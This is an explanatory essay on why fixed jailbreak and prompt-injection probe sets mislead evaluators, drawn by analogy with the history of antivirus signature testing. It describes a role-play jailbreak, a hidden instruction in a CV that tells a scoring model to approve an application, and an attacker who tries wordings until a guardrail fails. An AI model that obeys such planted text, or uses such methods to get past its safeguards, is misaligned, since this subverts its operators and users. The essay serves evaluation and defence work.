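# Lessons from antivirus testing for fixed jailbreak and prompt-injection probe sets

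## Signatures, probe sets and what a test score measures

Antivirus testing measures how well security products detect malware, meaning software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer. For many years products recognised malware mainly by matching stored patterns, and testers certified them on shared lists of known samples, above all the WildList, a monthly list of viruses confirmed to be spreading. High scores on such lists became a poor guide to protection once malware began to change its form from copy to copy or to target only a few chosen victims. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now often test in a similar way, by running a fixed collection of known attacks against a model or its filters and reporting the share that got through. How informative that number is depends on who else has the collection and what attackers do once they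 know about it.

### How a signature scanner works

An antivirus scanner searches files, memory and the parts of a disk that a computer starts from for code that matches a stored pattern, called a signature. Nobody can write a signature for a piece of malware until someone has caught a sample of it. The staff of ClamAV, an open-source scanner that dates from 2002, ask users to send in any infected file that the scanner fails to recognise. They then review the file and add to the database if necessary.

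The simplest signature is a hash, a short number computed from a whole file and used to identify it. Hashes are easy to make, but according to *File hash signatures*, a page in the manual for the ClamAV scanner, a hash stops matching if a single byte of the file changes. The method therefore works only on malware whose file never changes.

A signature taken from inside the file lasts longer. Human experts used to choose these by reading the malware's code. Kephart, in *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, an IBM patent from the 1990s, described how to automate the choice:

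1. Run an infected program on an isolated machine and let the virus infect decoy programs, which yields more copies of it.
2. Compare the copies and throw away every stretch of bytes that varies between them.
3. Of what remains, keep the machine instructions and drop the data (text, numbers, screen images), because the virus itself, or people trying to evade scanners, can alter data more easily.
4. Treat every run of a set length in the remaining code, typically 12 to 36 bytes, as a candidate signature.
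5. Estimate how likely each candidate is to turn up in ordinary programs, reject those above a threshold, and pick from the best of the rest.

The last step guards against false positives, which are harmless files wrongly treated as malware. Most 24-byte strings appear nowhere in any collection of ordinary programs, so searching for them would not separate good candidates from bad. Kephart's method counts much shorter sequences, with a maximum length set between three and eight bytes, and uses their frequencies to estimate how likely the whole string is to appear in an ordinary program.

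By this standard, a good signature appears in every copy of the known virus and not in legitimate software. It can detect malware that nobody has caught yet only if the matching is inexact. Kephart allowed a scanner to accept near matches, which increased false positives. ClamAV uses wildcards for the same purpose. In ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format*, the pattern aabbcc\*bbaacc matches any file that contains the first three bytes and then, after any number of other bytes, the second three. This wildcard lets the signature still match after changes that its writer anticipated.

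The signature then has to reach users. ClamAV (2021) describes how its own product does this. An updating program on the user's computer looks up the current version number of the database, downloads only the lines added or removed since the user's version, and checks their digital signature. It then loads the updated database as a test before replacing the old one. New versions usually come out once or twice a day, after a check for false positives. The scanner holds all the patterns in memory and compares each file with them. The daily database alone grew from about 1.6 million hash signatures and 4,000 content-based ones in October 2017 to more than 4 million and over 220,000 in December 2020, when it took up around 850 MB of memory.

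### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and guardrails

Developers train most public language models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a user's input meant to make the model comply anyway. For example, a user who expects the model to refuse to explain X might ask for a scene in a play where one character explains X to another.

A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone other than the user places in text the model reads, to divert the model from the task its user or operator gave it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats the line as an instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues,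 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the wishes of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which defeat those of its user.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) also uses "prompt injection" for a user's own attempt to override the operator's instructions, and calls the CV case "indirect". NIST attributes many of these weaknesses to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison misleads people. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

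A guardrail is a filter or control outside the model that blocks harmful inputs, outputs or actions. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak guardrails, sorts them by technique:

- rule-based guardrails look for keywords or fixed patterns;
- model-based guardrails use a trained classifier or signals from inside the language model;
- LLM-based guardrails ask a language model to judge the text.

Rule-based filters are the closest equivalent of antivirus signatures, and *SoK* notes that they can falter when a jailbreak departs from known patterns. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases for the same reason, since an attacker can keep rewording them. If anything, text filters have a harder task than the signatures produced by Kephart's procedure. A virus of that period usually carried some machine code that stayed the same from copy to copy, which a signature could match, whereas two prompts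 can ask for the same thing with hardly a word in common.

Classifiers handle rewording better, but most still depend on a list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined several detectors and found that those with public designs were built the same way, by training a small language model on a mix of harmless prompts and known jailbreaks or injections.

Developers commonly test these defences with probes. A probe is a stored input that attempts a jailbreak or a prompt injection, and a probe set is a fixed collection of probes that testers reuse across models or versions. The tester sends each probe, and a person or a program judges whether the response achieves the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of attempts judged successful.

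That rate needs a stated unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and found that four, about 1.2%, drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of such responses, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would have received one.

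### Blocking with a list and testing with it

A defender can use a list of known attacks to block those attacks, and a tester can use the same list to measure a defence.

Blocking known attacks is sensible even when the list is far from complete, because many attackers reuse what already works and a stored pattern stops them with little effort. Nasr and colleagues are highly critical of the detectors they studied, but acknowledge that such filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

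A list used for testing also has to represent attacks that aren't on it, because the tester wants to learn about attacks in general. It can do this only if the defence hasn't been tailored to the listed attacks. Suppose a vendor loads the hash of every file in a test collection into its scanner. The scanner will find all of them, and the perfect score will confirm that the update was installed correctly. The product would get the same score whether it was excellent or useless against everything else.

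With language models, the overlap tends to be less blatant. A developer trains a filter on published jailbreaks and tests it on other published jailbreaks, perhaps ones that use the same tricks in slightly different words. Or a team runs a probe set, fixes the failures it finds, and runs the same set on the next version. The second score then partly measures how thoroughly the team fixed those failures, even though nobody has cheated. Nasr and colleagues report that researchers now commonly evaluate defences on fixed datasets of known prompts, which worked against some earlier model when they were published. They see a high risk of overfitting, where a defence learns the examples but misses what they have in common.

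### The detection rate in use

The gap between a test score and protection in use comes down to one line of arithmetic. Let s be the share of the attacks a defence meets that are on the list. Let d_old be the share of listed attacks that it stops, and d_new the share of unlisted attacks that it stops. Then the overall detection rate is

D = s·d_old + (1 − s)·d_new

A test on the list estimates d_old. It gives no direct information about the other two quantities. Take, purely as an illustration, a defence with d_old = 0.99 and d_new = 0.40:

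| Share of attacks on the list (s) | Detection rate (D) | Missed per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 87% | 128 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 305 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 541 |
| 0 | 40% | 600 |

As s falls from 0.8 to 0.1, D falls from 87% to 46% and roughly four times as many attacks get through, although the product and its score on the list are the same in every row. The same product can therefore protect two customers very differently if one mostly receives mass-mailed malware and the other attracts attackers who write new malware for the attack.

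Suppose the defence initially stops 70% of listed attacks, and its makers then train it on the test list until it stops 99%, with d_new still at 0.40. The test score rises by 29 percentage points, but for a customer with s = 0.1, the detection rate rises only from 43% to 46%.

(D also leaves false positives out altogether. A filter that blocks every prompt has a D of 100%, so the figure needs the false positive rate beside it.)

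Defenders and attackers can both change s. Defenders raise it by collecting samples quickly and keeping the list current. In November 2025, ClamAV (2025) announced that it would retire old signatures based on how often they still matched anything in its own and its partners' data over an extended period. By mid-December, ClamAV (2025) reported, the main database had shrunk from 163 MB to 85 MB and the daily one from 62 MB to 22 MB. This roughly halved their combined size, and if ClamAV chose the right signatures to retire, s hardly changed. Attackers could then lower s by bringing back old malware, and ClamAV has promised to restore signatures if that happens.

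Any attacker who can buy the scanner or query the model can test attacks against it first and discard those it stops. For such an attacker, s is zero from the outset and D equals d_new. Even d_new overstates how well the defence does against this attacker, because it averages over all unlisted attacks and the attacker uses only those that have already passed.

### What a clean score proves

Sometimes a defence stops every probe in the set. Statisticians have a standard way to read a result with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

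upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has had the feared side effect. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the shortcut 3/n, which is close enough once n exceeds 30. For n = 300, both give about 1%. A defence that failed 1% of the time would still pass 300 tests in a row slightly less than one time in twenty.

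Kaur applies the bound to tests of AI models. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure; 0.1% takes about 3,000, and 0.01% about 30,000. Kaur argues against dismissing all clean results, because a set of a few hundred prompts is large enough to provide some evidence about harms that would show up in one response in a hundred.

All this assumes that the trials are independent random draws from the attacks of interest. Probe sets often fit this assumption poorly, even before considering how attackers behave, because many consist of a few templates with varied wording. A defence that stops one probe in a family of variants will probably stop the others. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of probes in a family and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1,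 300 probes carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. As a rough guide, this raises the upper bound from 1% to more than 3%.

Random sampling is even harder to arrange. The bound holds for the population the probes came from, and Kaur shows that it places no limit on the failure rate in another population without a further assumption linking the two. A tester would need a large collection of real attacks to sample from, and Kaur knows of no public one. In the formula for D, 300 clean passes on listed attacks support a d_old of about 0.99. If d_new is unknown, that guarantees a detection rate of 79% when s is 0.8, and 10% when s is 0.1.

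An attacker who chooses the attack breaks the assumption completely. If a guardrail fails on one wording in a thousand, a random sample of 300 wordings will miss the flaw about three times in four, and the tester will correctly report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. An attacker who tries one wording after another needs about a thousand attempts on average to find one that works, or fewer if each refusal hints at what to change. The attacker can then use only that wording, and the guardrail will fail every time.

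## How polymorphic and targeted malware escaped signatures

Polymorphic malware changes its form between copies, so a scanner with a signature for one copy misses the next. Targeted malware is built for a few victims, so an antivirus company may have no sample from which to write a signature, or may overlook the one it has. An attacker can combine the two techniques, but defenders responded to them differently.

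### Encrypted viruses

The first viruses that infected program files copied themselves byte for byte, so a scanner could find every copy by searching for one well-chosen stretch of code. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, recalls that early antivirus programs searched each file from end to end, which became too slow as the number of viruses grew. Almost all viruses were shorter than 4 KB, and most sat at the beginning or end of the file they infected, so engineers could limit the search to less than 8 KB of each program and still find the vast majority.

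Virus writers then began to encrypt their code. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambles the body when the infected program runs. Most used a new key for each copy, so the bytes of the body differed every time. The decryptor had to stay unencrypted because the processor runs it first. Cascade, one of the first encrypted viruses for the DOS operating system, carried the same decryptor in every copy. *Hunting For Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001), a white paper from the antivirus company Symantec, reports that these decryptors were usually distinctive enough for a scanner to match.

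A decryptor has far fewer bytes for a scanner to match than a whole virus. Nachenberg says most have 10 to 15 distinct bytes or more, and shorter signatures turn up by chance in clean files more often. Short signatures also led scanners to mistake one virus for another. Nachenberg and his colleagues therefore added a second check. When a decryptor signature matched, the scanner tried several simple decryption methods on the rest of the file and looked for the body of a known virus. This often worked because most virus writers used weak encryption.

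Some viruses then varied the decryptor within limits. Win95/Memorial, for example, could build 96 different decryptors. Vendors could in principle store a signature for each, but most decrypted the virus body and matched that instead. Ször and Ferrie found that some products still missed some of the copies. They attributed this to how closely an analyst had to study the virus to understand everything its generator could produce.

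### Polymorphic viruses

A polymorphic virus builds a new decryptor for every copy, with no practical limit on the number of forms. *Example decryptor*, a page hosted by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, names the 1260 virus as the first known example. Mark Washburn wrote it in the United States in 1990. It mixed in junk instructions that changed only how its decryptor looked, so nobody could extract a simple search string from the decryptor.

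In the early 1990s, a virus writer using the name Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, which let other people add polymorphism to their own viruses. Ször and Ferrie report that when Vesselin Bontchev tested scanners on files infected by viruses that used it, most scanners missed some of the files, occasionally as many as 10%. They explain that a user who replaces every detected file with a clean backup leaves the undetected ones in place, and those go on infecting other files. After enough rounds, every program on the machine can carry a copy that the scanner does not recognise.

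Bontchev's result also shows why one copy of a polymorphic virus is not enough for a test list. A scanner that misses 10% of copies will pass a one-copy test nine times out of ten. To find the weakness, the tester has to let the virus reproduce many times and scan all the offspring.

At first, vendors wrote a separate detection program for each mutation engine. Each program checked whether that engine could have produced the code at the start of a file. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) says that companies often spent days or months on the detection routines for a single virus. The programs also slowed the scanner and raised false alarms, since the better engines produced decryptors that were hard to tell from ordinary code.

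### Letting the virus decrypt itself

However much the decryptor varied, it had to produce the same virus body each time it ran. By the mid-1990s, several companies were using this fact in a method that Nachenberg calls generic decryption:

1. Load the suspect program into an emulator, a simulated computer from which it cannot reach the real one.
2. Run it from its first instruction, so that any decryptor starts unscrambling the body.
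3. At intervals, search the parts of simulated memory that have changed for ordinary signatures.
4. Stop when a signature matches or when the program has run for long enough to seem harmless.

The virus decrypts itself, so the strength of its encryption no longer matters, and the scanner can identify the exact virus because it sees the whole body. Nachenberg writes that a researcher could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours. *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses* points out that the older approach remained useful alongside this one, because a scanner can examine the decryptor first to decide whether decrypting the file is worth the time.

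Time was the main weakness of emulation. Nachenberg estimates that running every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long. If the emulator stops after a few instructions, a virus can evade it by starting with instructions that do nothing. Win95/Bistro, a virus from 2000, could run millions of such instructions before doing anything else. Other viruses acted only under particular conditions. Ször and Ferrie imagine a detection test run on a Sunday with several thousand samples that reproduce only from Monday to Friday. An emulator that did not allow for the date would miss all of these working viruses.

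Even so, emulation put defenders ahead for some years. In 2001, Ször and Ferrie wrote that most people in the field found polymorphic viruses boring. A virus writer might spend weeks or months on a new one, which often had too many bugs to spread, while a researcher might need between a few minutes and a few days to detect it. Scanners still used signatures to identify viruses throughout this period, but matched them against the decrypted body instead of the file as it arrived.

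### Metamorphic viruses

A metamorphic virus rewrites its working code for each copy, using different instructions that have the same effect, so it has no constant body for a scanner to find.

The simplest viruses that changed their own code still left plenty for a scanner to match. Win95/Regswap, from 1998, kept the same instructions but changed which registers (the processor's small internal storage slots) they used, and a signature with wildcards in the right places could allow for that. Win32/Ghost shuffled its ten subroutines, which can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, but each subroutine stayed the same inside, so an ordinary search string still found the virus. The number of possible variants is therefore a poor measure of how hard a virus is to detect, because detection depends on how much all the variants have in common.

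Win95/Zperm, which appeared in 2000, added and removed jumps and junk instructions, and sometimes swapped an instruction for an equivalent one. Its code never took a fixed form, even in memory, and Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search string could find it. Win95/Zmist went further by taking a program apart, inserting itself among the program's instructions and putting everything back together. It did not necessarily have an identifiable starting point, which defeated scanners that relied on looking where viruses usually began.

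Defenders also looked for regularities other than fixed strings of bytes, both in the shape of the file and in what the code did as it ran. The encrypted form of Zmist enlarges a program's data section by at least 32 KB in memory without enlarging it on disk, and a scanner can check for that, but harmless programs that decompress themselves when they start can look the same. In one class of variants of ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus, two registers always held the same values when the virus made a certain call to the operating system, so an emulator could stop at that call and check them.

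Such checks needed a scanner that could run small detection programs, and not all could. Ször and Ferrie warn that if the vendor had to change the scanner itself, users on some platforms could wait weeks or months for the update. Vendors also did badly on a virus that they knew would be in a test. Ször and Ferrie note that *Virus Bulletin*, a magazine that tests antivirus products, regularly used ACG in its tests, and that most products still missed it from time to time.

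### Packers and variants made on a server

Metamorphic code is difficult to write, and packing gave malware authors an easier alternative. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a routine that restores it in memory when it runs. The author can pack the same malware again and get a file with a new hash. The program restored in memory stays the same, and sometimes the restoring routine does too. However, a signature for that routine risks flagging legitimate software, because legitimate companies also pack their programs.

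In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur describe PolyUnpack, a tool from Royal and colleagues that does not need to recognise the packer. It records the code in the file before the program runs, then runs the program one instruction at a time and compares the executed code with that record. Any code that was not there at the start must have been unpacked, and the tool saves it for analysis. In tests on a collection of suspected malware, it found unpacking in many samples that a popular signature-based tool had missed.

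With server-side polymorphism, the attacker keeps the mutation engine on a web server, which makes a new variant for each visitor or download, so a file hash may match only one victim's copy. For years, analysts had been able to generate more samples from one copy of a polymorphic virus, because the virus carried its engine with it. Kephart's signature extractor did this with decoy programs to study how the copies varied. A file from the server contains only the finished variant, so analysts have to keep downloading to get more. The attacker can also change the engine, or stop serving an analyst, without anyone seeing the server's code.

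Vendors responded in part by moving some of their detection to servers. In a cloud lookup, the product on the user's computer sends the vendor a file's hash or other details and receives a verdict. The vendor can then use information that no single computer has, such as how many customers have the same file and when it first appeared. A variant generated for a single download stands out because popular software exists as identical copies on many machines. Rarity is weak evidence on its own, though, since a new program that a company wrote for its own staff is just as rare.

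Behaviour monitoring watches what a file does on the real machine and ignores its form. Malware can change its bytes freely but still has to carry out its task, such as recording keystrokes and sending them out. But legitimate programs do many of the same things. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already raised this objection when viruses were mostly an academic subject. A virus uses operating system services that also have legitimate uses, so a monitor needs a definition of illegitimate use that a computer can check. Cohen suggested raising an alarm when a program did something rare in normal use, and accepted that an attacker who knew the alarm's threshold could keep the virus below it.

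### What the impossibility proofs cover

Computer scientists have proved several limits on virus detection. The proofs are correct as far as anyone knows, but people often draw stronger conclusions from them than they support.

Cohen's is the oldest. Suppose that D is a program that examines any other program and answers correctly, every time, whether it is a virus. Somebody could then write a program P that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

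if D(P) says "virus", do nothing; otherwise, infect other programs

If the detector D calls the program P a virus, P does nothing and D has raised a false alarm. If D calls P harmless, P spreads and D has missed a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Selçuk and colleagues mention a small gap in this proof that Steinparz found in 1991: if D is itself a virus, it can correctly call P a virus, because running P runs D. Cohen had already closed the gap in 1989 with a different proof, which shows that a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can do this for every case.

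The theorem rules out a detector that classifies every possible program correctly. It does not establish how many mistakes a real detector will make on the files people have. Cohen also observed that for any given virus, some scheme could detect it, and that for any given scheme, some virus could evade it.

Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, found an exception to the first half of that observation. In logical notation, with A standing for a detection program and V for a virus, the two results differ in the order of the quantifiers:

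- Cohen: for every A there is a V that A does not detect correctly.
- Chess and White: there is a V that no A detects correctly.

Their virus spreads only if a subroutine inside it returns "false". When it spreads, it replaces that subroutine in the new copy with a random program. For any detector, one possible copy therefore contains that detector and contradicts it in the same way as Cohen's P. Even an analyst who had the virus and understood it completely could not write a detector for it that is free of both misses and false positives.

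Chess and White say that the practical effect is small. Most random subroutines would do nothing useful, so the virus would hardly spread. A false alarm on a program one step away from being the virus would bother nobody. They add that every widely used scanner would wrongly flag an enormous number of possible files, which does not matter because those files are not on anyone's computer.

Real scanners look for known viruses of limited size, which is an easier problem. Spinellis showed in *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (2003) that this problem is still hard in the worst case. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true.

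Spinellis constructs a virus that works through these combinations as it reproduces. Each copy has three parts, (f, s, c). The function f produces the next copy and contains the formula, s records whether any combination has worked so far, and c counts the combinations tried. Take the formula (x₀ or x₁) and not x₀. The first copy starts with s = false and c = 0, and each generation tries one more combination:

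| Combination | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | s in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations, the virus has become (f, true, 4). With N variables there are 2ᴺ combinations, and the virus can become (f, true, 2ᴺ) only if the formula has a solution. A detector that could always tell quickly whether (f, true, 2ᴺ) is a descendant of the original virus could therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

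A scanner could avoid this problem by accepting a few false positives and flagging anything that contains f, whatever the values of s and c. It would sometimes flag a form the virus can never take, but it would catch all the real ones, and Spinellis notes that its running time would grow only in proportion to the length of the file. He leaves open whether metamorphic viruses could one day vary so much that a scanner would have to choose between many false alarms and many misses.

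Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) tested that question experimentally in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*. Shellcode is a short piece of machine code that an attacker injects into a running program through a flaw. Polymorphic shellcode begins with a decoder, much as an encrypted virus begins with a decryptor. The researchers had six existing polymorphic engines each encode the same shellcode 10,000 times, then scored how varied each engine's decoders were. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91, on a scale where random bytes score 1.00. Several engines left obvious fixed marks, and one that scored 0.63 put the same nine bytes in every decoder, which would make a good signature.

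Song and colleagues also wanted to know how much variety was possible in principle, so they ran a search program for several weeks to find 10-byte sequences that modify nearby code, as a decoder must. It found about two million, with no sign of running out, and their byte frequencies had no common pattern. The researchers concluded that defenders would do better to model normal traffic than to model every possible attack.

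This is good evidence that no short list of byte patterns covers all self-modifying code. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the researchers say that the sequences are simpler than full decoders. Two million examples are also a tiny fraction of the 2⁸⁰ possible strings of that length, so the claim that such code "saturates" the space rests on how widely the examples are spread. The experiment also examined how the code looks before it runs. Polychronakis's dissertation, *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks*, describes a system that runs suspicious network data in an emulator and recognises shellcode, including polymorphic shellcode, by its behaviour, without a signature for any particular attack. Song and colleagues warn against reading their results as a call to abandon signatures immediately.

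*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) sensibly concludes that because perfect detection is impossible, we should aim for methods that work well in practice. The attacks that most embarrassed the antivirus industry around 2012 had little to do with undecidability, or even with polymorphism.

### Stuxnet and Flame

Edwards, Ford and Szappanos (2016), in *Effectively testing APT defences*, define a targeted attack as one against a small set of valuable systems, chosen in advance, to steal data or do damage. They prefer this term to the industry's "advanced persistent threat", because some companies define that as an attack that goes undetected, which would mean no product could ever detect one.

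Targeted malware can evade a signature scanner without changing its form. A mass-mailed worm soon reaches somebody who sends it to an antivirus company, but malware sent to three people in one ministry may never reach anyone who would recognise it. The vendor may not get the sample it needs to write a signature until investigators arrive after the theft.

Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, which most observers attribute to governments, showed how long targeted malware could go undetected. Stuxnet was a worm built to attack the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Duqu was related to it, and Flame also turned up on Iranian computers. In June 2012, shortly after Flame was discovered, Mikko Hyppönen, chief research officer of the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, wrote about the industry's record in a column for *Wired*, also on F-Secure's site as *On Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame* (2012). He wrote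 that Stuxnet went undetected for more than a year after its release and was found only when an antivirus firm in Belarus looked into computers in Iran that were having problems. Duqu also went undetected for over a year.

Flame is the most instructive of the three, because the companies had samples. When Hyppönen's team searched its archive, it found copies dating from 2010 and 2011. Automated systems had collected them, but nothing had marked them as worth a closer look. Other companies found that they had received copies even earlier. Hyppönen called this a failure for F-Secure and for the antivirus industry in general, and wrote that "we were out of our league, in our own game." (The *Wired* text, which Schneier (2012), in *The Failure of Anti-Virus Companies to Catch Military Malware*, quotes, has "spectacular" before "failure".)

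A malware sample is no use until somebody realises that it is malicious. Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame were designed to make that less likely. According to Hyppönen, they did not use custom packers or otherwise disguise their code, as polymorphic viruses do, which might have attracted attention. Stuxnet and Duqu had components with digital signatures (the cryptographic kind that vouches for a program's publisher), so they looked like trustworthy software. Flame used common programming libraries, which made it resemble a business database system. A scanner that flagged packed or unusual code would have detected little that was suspicious in these programs.

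Stuxnet had one intended victim, but it spread by USB stick and infected more than 100,000 computers. It still went unnoticed for over a year, which suggests that even widespread malware can escape early discovery if it causes no trouble on most of the machines it reaches.

### Testing against scanners before release

Another reason for the failure, according to Hyppönen, was that the attackers had tested their malware against all the relevant antivirus products before using it, as far as his company could tell. This was an inference, since nobody outside the operations had seen the testing, but it would have been easy to do. The products were on public sale, and the attackers could revise their malware until no product raised an alarm. The practice was not limited to governments. Softpedia (2012) reported security writer Bruce Schneier's view that all malware developers test their work against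 antivirus software.

Cohen's proof contains an idealised version of the same procedure. His program P runs the detector on itself and behaves according to the result. An attacker with a copy of the product runs the same check by hand, and the result is useful against real, imperfect scanners, not only against the perfect detector that Cohen proved cannot exist.

When an attacker scans malware with an antivirus product before releasing it, a clean result holds only for the signatures the product had that day. If the attacker then sends the malware to a million people, somebody will report it and the vendor will add a signature, but if it goes to only ten people, the result may remain valid for a year or more. Testing before release is therefore most useful to targeted attackers, who can in turn justify spending more time on it.

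Vendors can make the attacker's test less reliable by running part of the detection on their own servers. An attacker who disconnects the test machine from the internet gets no cloud lookups, and so learns only how the local part of the product will react. An attacker who leaves it connected may be showing the new malware to the vendor. Prevalence checks are also hard to test against, because a file made for one victim will still be rare when it arrives, even if its contents passed the scan. Attackers can still test against the signature component, because the vendor has to deliver it to every customer.

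### The New York Times intrusion

The best-known figure for how antivirus software fared against a targeted attack comes from *The New York Times*'s account of an attack on its own network. In October 2012, the newspaper published an investigation into the wealth of the family of Wen Jiabao, then China's prime minister. *Hackers in China Attacked The Times for Last 4 Months* (Perlroth, 2013) reported that intruders had entered the network around September 13, as the reporting neared completion. They obtained every employee's password and used the passwords to get into the personal computers of 53 employees. Investigators suspected that the attack had started with an email carrying a malicious link or attachment, but could not confirm this.

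Over three months, the attackers installed 45 pieces of custom malware. The newspaper used Symantec's antivirus products, but they identified the attackers' software as malicious and quarantined it only once, according to Mandiant, the security company the newspaper hired to investigate.

Symantec at first declined to comment on a customer. The next day it issued a statement, quoted in The Next Web's *China calls The New York Times' claims of hacking 'groundless'* (2013), saying that its products also included reputation-based detection and behaviour-based blocking, meant specifically for sophisticated attacks, and that turning on only the signature-based part was not enough. The statement ended, "Anti-virus software alone is not enough." CNNMoney (2013) took this to mean that the *Times* had not deployed the more advanced tools, although Symantec did not say outright which components the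 newspaper had switched on.

Symantec's product detected one of the 45 pieces, or about 2%, but that rate is not an estimate of how often the product would stop a new targeted attack. The case is public because the intruders got in, and an attack blocked on the first day would have produced no investigation or news story. The 45 pieces also came from one group working inside one network, and the group presumably noticed what worked, so the pieces are far from independent trials. If Symantec's account of the settings is right, the figure reflects the signature component and is weak evidence about the full product.

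The case does show that a product with a high test score could give almost no protection against a particular attacker. Greenberg (2013), in *Symantec Gets A Black Eye In Chinese Hack Of The New York Times*, noted that Symantec had just received 5.5 out of 6 for protection on Windows 7 in an enterprise antivirus test, ahead of McAfee, Kaspersky and Microsoft. The score can be correct despite the failure at the *Times*, because the intruders were not using the malware that the tester had chosen. Within days, KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported that hackers had also got into *The Washington Post*, another Symantec customer.

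### Where signatures kept their value

After the discovery of Flame, MIT Technology Review (2012) published an article titled *The Antivirus Era Is Over*. Hyppönen concluded more narrowly that consumer antivirus products cannot protect well against malware from well-funded states, but can protect against the banking trojans, keystroke loggers and email worms that most people are likely to meet. For serious targeted attacks, he recommended several layers of defence, such as allowing only approved applications to run and monitoring the traffic in and out of an organisation's network.

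Few methods are as efficient as signatures against mass-distributed malware. An analyst writes a signature once, and every customer's scanner can then apply it with almost no extra effort. This became harder in later years as the number of new samples grew enormously. A signature that matches the body of a virus also identifies the virus, which a user needs to know to repair an infected file. The methods that replaced fixed strings were often less precise. For example, the check on file shape can mistake a compressed program for Zmist.

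Some of the most ingenious viruses did little harm. Ször and Ferrie acknowledge that metamorphic DOS viruses such as ACG never became a significant problem for users, but they worried about what would happen if somebody used the same techniques in a fast-spreading worm. A defender who judged the threat by the cleverest known virus would have overestimated the danger to ordinary computers at the time.

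Targeted attackers sometimes reused existing tools too. Dark Reading's *Did Chinese Hackers Hit NY Times* reports that one of the remote-access programs in the *Times* intrusion had appeared in earlier attacks and was free for anyone to download. Edwards and colleagues analyze a targeted attack that began with an emailed Word document, which the attackers had made with a ready-made kit. The document tried to exploit three Microsoft Office flaws, catalogued between 2012 and 2014, and hid its payload with a one-byte key, a scheme about as weak as those that scanners were breaking in the early 1990s. A multi-layered product could have stopped the attack at several points, from the email filter to the component that watches for programs recording keystrokes.

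The same authors say that even a capable attacker, such as an intelligence agency, could choose a commercial kit because it looks unsophisticated, which makes the operation easier to disown when someone discovers it.

When an attacker reuses a known tool, defenders have a chance of detecting it but can still miss it. Perlroth reports that the intruders got into the *Times*'s computers with a strain of malware that experts associated with earlier attacks from China. Investigators recognised the strain afterwards, but they found only one occasion on which the antivirus software had quarantined anything. An attacker can recompile or repack a known program so that it no longer contains the bytes a signature matches.

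## The standard antivirus test sets and why their scores lost meaning

### The EICAR test file

The best-known antivirus test uses a harmless file. In the early 1990s, members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, wrote it for EICAR, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. Most vendors made their scanners react to it as if it were a virus. According to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006), it is a working DOS program of 68 printable characters with no viral code. When it runs, it prints a message identifying the file as the standard antivirus test file.

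The EICAR test file is for users who want to check that they have installed a scanner properly, or to see what an alert looks like. EICAR compares using a real virus for this to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. The file is a program made up only of ordinary characters, so a helpdesk worker could dictate it over the telephone and the caller could type it into a text editor.

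The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body of vendors and test laboratories, reduces detection of the EICAR file to three checks in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016): the file starts with the 68 characters, is at most 128 characters long, and has only blank space after the first 68. A program that made only these checks would detect the EICAR file every time but no malware. In *Test Files and Product Evaluation* (2010), Harley, Myers and Willems wrote that they would not be surprised to find fake antivirus products that detected the EICAR file.

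A detection therefore shows that a scanner is present, switched on and scanning files of that type. Under version 1.0 of the magazine Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, engineers scanned the file to confirm that a product was working before starting the real test.

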